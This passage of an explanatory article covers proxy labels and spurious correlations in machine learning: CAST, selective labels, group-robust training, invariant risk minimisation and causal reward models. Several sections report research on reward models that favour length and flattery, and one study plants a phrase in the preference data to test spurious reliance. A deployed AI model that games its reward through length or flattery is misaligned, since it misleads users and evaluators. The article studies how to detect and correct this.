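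Even if COMPAS had clearly passed the test, that would not have shown that it predicts crime. Coston stresses that rearrest is a doubtful proxy and that the data leave out defendants who stayed in jail. The test can catch a model that predicts the wrong thing, but only if the developer thinks to name that thing and has a reasonable outcome to compare it with.

### When a proxy leads to better decisions

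Avoiding proxies has drawbacks too. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021) argue in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* that a model can get the size of an effect badly wrong and still lead to the right decision. For example, a company that sends a customer an offer whenever doing so raises the chance of a purchase by more than 1 percentage point only needs to know whether the increase exceeds that threshold.

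Suppose the true effect for some customer is 2 points. The company could estimate it from a small randomised experiment, which is unbiased but noisy, or from a large set of ordinary sales records, which is precise but biased. With normally distributed estimates, the chances of wrongly withholding the offer might be:

| Data | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Chance of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
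| Small experiment | 2.0 points | 1.5 points | 25% |
| Large record, moderate bias | 1.5 points | 0.3 points | 5% |
| Large record, strong bias | 0.8 points | 0.3 points | 75% |

More data would make the moderately biased estimate almost always right about the decision and the strongly biased one almost always wrong. But the company can't tell from the sales records alone which of the two estimates it has.

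Predicting the outcome instead of the effect can also work well. Fernández-Loría and Provost used data on nearly 14 million people from Criteo, an advertising company that had shown an ad to a random 85% of them. One model estimated how much the ad raised each person's chance of a conversion, such as a purchase. The other predicted who would convert without the ad, using training data only from people who hadn't seen it. The second model had less than a sixth as much training data, yet targeting the people it ranked highest produced at least as many conversions at any given cost.

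The ad had the most effect on people who were already likely to convert, and conversions are much easier to predict than the effect of an ad on them. Fernández-Loría and Provost say that the causal model should win in theory with enough data, but that collecting it might cost too much. They list three conditions in which predicting outcomes can be a reasonable substitute:

- People with higher predicted outcomes also tend to benefit more from the treatment.
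- Outcomes are easier to estimate than effects, because of limited experimental data or a weaker signal.
- The decision-maker only needs to rank people, for example to choose the top 10%.

The tutoring example from the first section doesn't meet the first condition, because the student most likely to fail gained nothing from tutoring. Fernández-Loría and Provost also cite poor results from using outcome models to retain customers, some of whom react badly to being contacted. A ranking also can't show whether to treat anyone at all. Doctors who ranked heart patients perfectly by their risk of death would still not have known that encainide and flecainide would raise that risk.

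This is why Fernández-Loría and Provost, who defend the use of proxies, still want companies to test the resulting decisions in randomised experiments. Comparing two policies usually takes much less data than training a model of how each person will respond. In ten months, with fewer than 1,500 patients, CAST showed that two drugs that greatly improved the proxy were killing people.

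## Which changes to labels, data and training reduce the problem?

After CAST, doctors could stop prescribing the two drugs. A developer whose model fails a similar test usually wants to repair it instead, and can change the labels, the cases in the record or the training method. These changes address different causes of failure, so a developer who hasn't found the cause can easily choose a change that doesn't fix it.

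### When the better label arrives late

If the label measures the wrong thing, the direct fix is to change it, as the health-cost researchers did when they trained a model on illness instead of spending. Sometimes a better label exists but takes years to collect. *Learning Under Random Distributional Shifts* (Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler, 2024) studies the placement of asylum seekers, where an agency wants to predict how people will do in the long run in each location. Long-term outcomes are available only for people who arrived years ago, and conditions may have changed since then. Recent arrivals have only early outcomes.

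The researchers combine the two. They learn from the older group how early outcomes relate to later ones, then average the resulting forecasts over the early outcomes of the recent group. In a made-up example, half of the older group had a job after one year. After two years, 80% of those people and 20% of the others had one, which makes 50% overall. In the recent group, only 30% have a job after one year. The old record alone gives a forecast of 50%, the recent early outcomes alone give 30%, and the combination gives

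0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38

Bansak and colleagues prove that if conditions change in many small, random ways that don't build on one another, the error from changes between the two groups is roughly proportional to the variance that the older data leave unexplained. In the example, that variance is 0.25 for the old record alone and 0.16 for the combination, so this part of the squared error falls by 36%. The combination also had substantially lower errors than either alternative on real data about asylum seekers in the Netherlands and an early childhood programme in the United States.

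It could do worse if the recent group arrived in an unusual year, such as a pandemic year, and conditions then returned to normal. If having a job is a poor measure of how people are doing, all three forecasts have that flaw.

### Randomised decisions and recorded failures

Even correct labels can come from a distorted set of cases. If an institution makes some decisions at random, hidden factors can't influence those decisions, and the resulting data can show what a treatment does and how rejected cases would have turned out.

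In the clinic example, the doctors' records favoured treatment A, although B's true success rate was 5 percentage points higher. A trial that randomly gave each treatment to 1,000 patients would put B ahead about 99% of the time.

A lender can also address selective labels by lending to a random sample of the applicants it would normally reject. If it lends to 100 of 2,000 such applicants and 60 repay, it can estimate that about 60% of all 2,000 would have repaid, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. In training, it can count each of the 100 cases twenty times so that they represent the whole group.

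The experiment results in 40 bad loans, and in other settings the harm may be unacceptable. A court can't release dangerous defendants at random to improve its data. It could randomise only close cases, but it would then learn only about those. The experiment also has to continue if people adapt to the model, and it doesn't fix a label that measures the wrong outcome.

Recording failures solves a narrower problem, because it shows only whether a habit is correlated with success. In the example of the early-rising founders, a random sample of 100 failed founders would usually be enough to tell the three possibilities apart. Failed founders can be hard to find later, so it is better to list all the companies when they start.

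### Examples that differ in one feature

Counterfactual augmentation adds training examples in which a suspected feature changes while quality stays fixed. The employer who predicted skill from a noisy test and the polish of applicants' CVs could write a plain and a polished version of the same CV and train the model to give both the same forecast. With a as the weight on the test and b as the weight on polish, training would then minimise

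(1 − a − b)² + a² + 0.25b² + μb²

where μ reflects how many pairs there are and how much they count. Without the pairs, the weights are 0.17 on the test and 0.67 on polish. They become 0.36 and 0.29 when μ is 1, and 0.48 and 0.05 when μ is 10. The weight on the test moves towards 0.5, its best value when used alone, so this works better than deleting polish from a finished model. The employer still gives up some accuracy for as long as polish tracks skill.

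Developers use the same idea to keep reward models from favoring length and flattery. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier method called RRM, which adds altered examples to the training data, including pairs that count as ties. On RewardBench, a common test of reward models, RRM raised a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 83.2% to 85.9%, but accuracy on safety questions fell from 89.7% to 81.0%. The researchers had to modify RRM to fit their training method, so the original might do better.

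A language model usually writes the altered examples, and it may change more than the developer asked for. One precaution is to rewrite an answer twice, first making it longer and then shortening the longer version. Comparing the two rewrites isolates length better than comparing either with the original, because both include side effects of rewriting. This method only helps with features that someone already suspects, and extra length sometimes does improve an answer.

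### Why a few exceptions can outweigh thousands of ordinary cases

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pictures, all of cows on grass or camels on sand. A rule based on shape and a rule based on background make the same prediction for every picture, so adding more pictures of the same kind gives no evidence for one rule over the other. Three pictures of cows on sand would give such evidence, because the two rules label them differently. If we assume each rule is wrong 1% of the time, the correct label for each new picture is 99 times as likely under the shape rule as under the background rule, and the three labels together are about 970,000 times as likely.

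This calculation assumes that the learner chooses between two rules. A large network can also use the background and memorise the three exceptions. Exceptions also help less when the correlate carries information that nothing else supplies, as polish did for the employer. Developers therefore often have to collect exceptions and give them extra influence during training.

### Training for the worst group

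Group-robust training does this by replacing the average error with the error in whichever group does worst:

minimise over f: max over groups g of E[ℓ(f(x), y) | g]

Suppose 2% of the employer's past applicants used a CV-writing service, and polish is unrelated to skill among them. Ordinary training gives an average squared error of 1.20 for this group and 0.17 for the other applicants. No formula can get below 0.50 for this group, and using the test alone gives 0.50 for both groups. Group-robust training therefore drops polish completely. This raises the average error over all applicants from 0.19 to 0.50, which is a serious drawback if the mix of applicants never changes.

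Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, where models had to tell waterbirds from landbirds and recognise blond hair. Only 56 of the 4,795 bird pictures used in training showed a waterbird on land. The table gives each model's accuracy on new pictures from the group where it did worst.

| Training settings | Birds, ordinary | Birds, group-robust | Hair, ordinary | Hair, group-robust |
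|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Training stopped early | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With the usual settings, the networks memorised the exceptions, which left almost nothing for group-robust training to correct. A strong penalty or stopping training early prevents this, so the network has to trade accuracy on one group for accuracy on another. Average accuracy fell slightly, for example from 97.3% with ordinary training to 93.2% with group-robust training and early stopping on the bird data.

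Training with the method requires knowing which group each case belongs to, but the trained model can be used without that information. The researchers knew the groups in the bird pictures because they had pasted the birds onto the backgrounds.

### Looking for links that stay the same

Group-robust training needs a group in which the misleading correlation does not hold. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposes a method that needs the correlation only to vary in strength between known environments, such as different hospitals or years.

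One test uses coloured pictures of digits. The digit's shape gives the right label 75% of the time in every environment. Colour gives it 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment. Colour is more accurate than shape both on average across the training environments and in the worse of the two, so group-robust training across environments would also produce a model that relies on colour. The only sign in the training data that colour is unreliable is that its accuracy differs between the two environments.

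Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation Φ, which is a way of summarising the features, and a predictor w that uses it. With Rₑ for the average error in environment e, the method will

minimise Σ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), where w must be the best predictor from Φ in every environment

In practice, the researchers replace this strict condition with a penalty that grows if rescaling the forecasts would lower the error in some environment.

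Suppose the employer has two offices, and the error variance of polish, v, is 0.25 in the first and 1 in the second. The best weights on the test and polish are 1/6 and 2/3 in the first office but 1/3 and 1/3 in the second, so no single pair of weights is best in both. For rescaling not to help, a forecast has to satisfy

a + b = (a + b)² + a² + vb²

Subtracting the first office's equation from the second's leaves 0.75b² = 0, so polish must get no weight and the test gets its usual 1/2.

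### When invariance fails

A second misleading feature can make the method fail in this example. Suppose the employer also rates applicants' confidence in interviews, with an error variance of 1 in the first office and 0.25 in the second. The sum of polish and confidence then has an error variance of 1.25 in both offices, so it looks stable. In both offices, the best forecast based on the test and this sum gives a weight of 0.19 to the test and 0.31 each to polish and confidence. Its error is 0.19, compared with 0.50 for the test alone, and IRM would choose it. In a third office where polish and confidence vary as much as in the first but are unrelated to skill and to each other, the forecast's error would be about 1.

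In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analyze classification with linear models and unlimited data. They prove that invariant risk minimization (IRM) finds the best predictor that uses only stable features if there are more training environments than unstable features, meaning those whose link with the label varies. Otherwise, IRM relies on unstable features, and a predictor that uses only those can even have a lower training error than the best stable one. Photographs typically have far more unstable features than developers have training environments.

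For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a predictor can look almost perfectly invariant in the training environments and still behave like an ordinary model in environments that differ enough. If the unstable links reverse, its accuracy is close to zero. This proves that such predictors exist but doesn't show that training will find them, and Arjovsky and colleagues report that two environments were often enough in their experiments. But *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) adds that IRM can prefer a truly invariant predictor that does worse in new environments, and that chance differences between samples can make a good predictor look unstable.

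### Why ordinary training is hard to beat

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven datasets, each covering several environments. Carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best results on all seven datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also point out that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, since developers can't tune a model on environments they haven't seen.

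*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that the added penalties make a model fit its training data less well, which hurts its performance everywhere. It proposes reducing the penalty only as far as possible without raising the training error. Bansak and colleagues offer another explanation, that real conditions may change for so many small reasons that no link stays fixed.

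Settings also matter a lot in ordinary training. *Unlocking AI outside the training distribution* (Puli, 2024) compares two combinations of settings for recognising hair colour. One reached 72.8% accuracy on the worst group, 20 points more than the other.

These results don't make ordinary training safe. Puli describes changes in conditions that can make a model do worse than random guessing, whether it was trained in the ordinary way or on balanced data. In one simulation, a linear model classified all 1,000 training cases correctly, but its accuracy fell below 40% once the shortcut's link with the label changed. Changing the measure of error to discourage extremely confident scores raised accuracy to nearly 100%. Nobody has to identify the shortcut to make this change, but the simulation included a stable feature that determined the label perfectly, and the employer has no such feature.

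### Retraining only the last layer

A network may learn a useful feature but give it too little weight. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that networks trained normally on pictures learn features of both the object and the background. Its method retrains only the last layer, which turns features into a prediction, on a small dataset in which each combination of object and background is equally common.

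In a set of bird pictures where half the waterbirds are on land and half are on water, the background alone doesn't help identify the type of bird. A small set can be enough to retrain the last layer because that layer has far fewer weights than the whole network.

As *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) notes, assembling this balanced set still requires someone to know what to balance. The method also can't recover a feature that never reaches the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) found that networks sometimes discard important features before that point. Choosing features from all the layers significantly improved accuracy on the worst-performing group in several standard tests. The claim that retraining the last layer is sufficient therefore seems too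 strong, but it takes little compute, so it is a good first thing to try.

### Two causal reward models

Many corrections for reward models target one named feature, usually length. Two methods from 2026 try to be more general.

Yang and colleagues' method, CausalRM, splits a language model's internal summary of an answer into two parts and computes the reward from only the first. Training fits a second predictor of people's preferences to the other part, while changing the summary to make that predictor fail. This should leave the information that matters to the reward in the first part and the rest in the second.

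The researchers compared it with an ordinary reward model and two earlier methods, InfoRM and GoalRM. InfoRM is designed to filter out information that doesn't help predict preferences, and GoalRM learns to represent the goal an answer is leading towards. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter maths model gave the right final answer after training with each.

| Reward model | Problem sets used in training | Other problem sets |
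|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Ordinary | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| InfoRM | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| GoalRM | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| CausalRM | 74.0% | 89.6% |

The gain over GoalRM is small, but a separate test on conversations gives clearer evidence. The researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. When they later added it to both kinds of answer equally often, the ordinary reward model was 11.4 points less accurate than without any tampering, compared with 1.7 points for CausalRM.

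Despite its name, CausalRM isn't guaranteed to separate causes from correlates. It sorts information by whether that information predicts people's choices, and the added phrase did predict them in training. The training objective alone doesn't explain why the phrase had little effect on CausalRM, so other features that predict choices might still affect it.

CARP, a method from Lu and colleagues, is based on the idea that a good answer reveals what the question was. They train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical summary of the question from the answer, using four answers to each question so that differences in style tend to cancel out. The reward model's training then favours answers that allow a closer reconstruction.

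The decoder preferred an original answer to a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. On RewardBench, CARP scored higher than RRM with the 9-billion-parameter model (86.8% to 85.9%) but lower with a 2-billion-parameter model (74.5% to 75.5%). When CARP chose the best of eight answers, its length-adjusted win rate was 49.9%, compared with 48.3% for the ordinary reward model. Their unadjusted win rates were the same.

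CARP was slightly worse than the ordinary model on safety questions. A refusal can look off-topic, so the researchers switch off the new term in extreme cases. They also warn that it may favour answers that are on topic but false.

### When the problem moves to another feature

In Lamparth and colleagues' length-penalty experiment, the strongest penalty shortened answers from 204 to 170 tokens. Under that penalty, stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56% to 41%.

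Flattery didn't change significantly in that experiment, but a penalty on length could favour it in others. The researchers looked at 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after allowing for differences between models and prompts.

The researchers propose a test for corrections to a reward model. Developers use the original and corrected reward models to train a language model or choose among its answers, then compare the results. They measure true quality as well as length, confidence and flattery, and repeat the test with at least two starting models. If quality rises and the other unwanted features don't change, the correction worked. If quality doesn't rise and another feature shifts, the problem has moved to that feature. If quality falls without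 such a shift, the correction went too far. The researchers prove that these measurements are enough to distinguish the three outcomes.

They applied part of this test to two published corrections for length. One cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across a set of questions. Yet among answers to the same question, all four leading reward models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them this bias was stronger than their original bias for or against length. The other correction still improved true quality for four of five reward models.

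By this standard, the evidence for the two causal methods is incomplete. Yang and colleagues checked final answers after training, and Lu and colleagues checked the length and win rate of chosen answers, but neither group reported what happened to confidence. The proposed test is also limited because it covers only the features that someone measures and needs a trustworthy measure of quality, which developers often lack.

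### Features nobody named and labels that are wrong

Counterfactual pairs, group-robust training and last-layer retraining all require someone to name the misleading feature, at least indirectly. Bird pictures balanced for background could still be unbalanced for lighting, and the model could rely on lighting instead. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) doesn't require anyone to name features, but it needs environments in which the misleading correlations vary. Randomising decisions removes the influence of hidden factors on who gets treated, but a model trained on the results can still use a correlate such as polish to predict who does well.

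Methods that work only on features cannot repair a label that measures the wrong thing. Suppose several hospitals use the cost of care as their label, and at every hospital Black patients cost less than equally ill White patients. The link between patients' features and cost is stable across hospitals, so IRM would keep it. Group-robust training would push the model to predict cost well for both groups, which the commercial algorithm already did. A new last layer would learn from the same costs, and randomly enrolling patients would show how the programme affects spending. To find the sickest patients, the hospitals would still need a label that measures illness.
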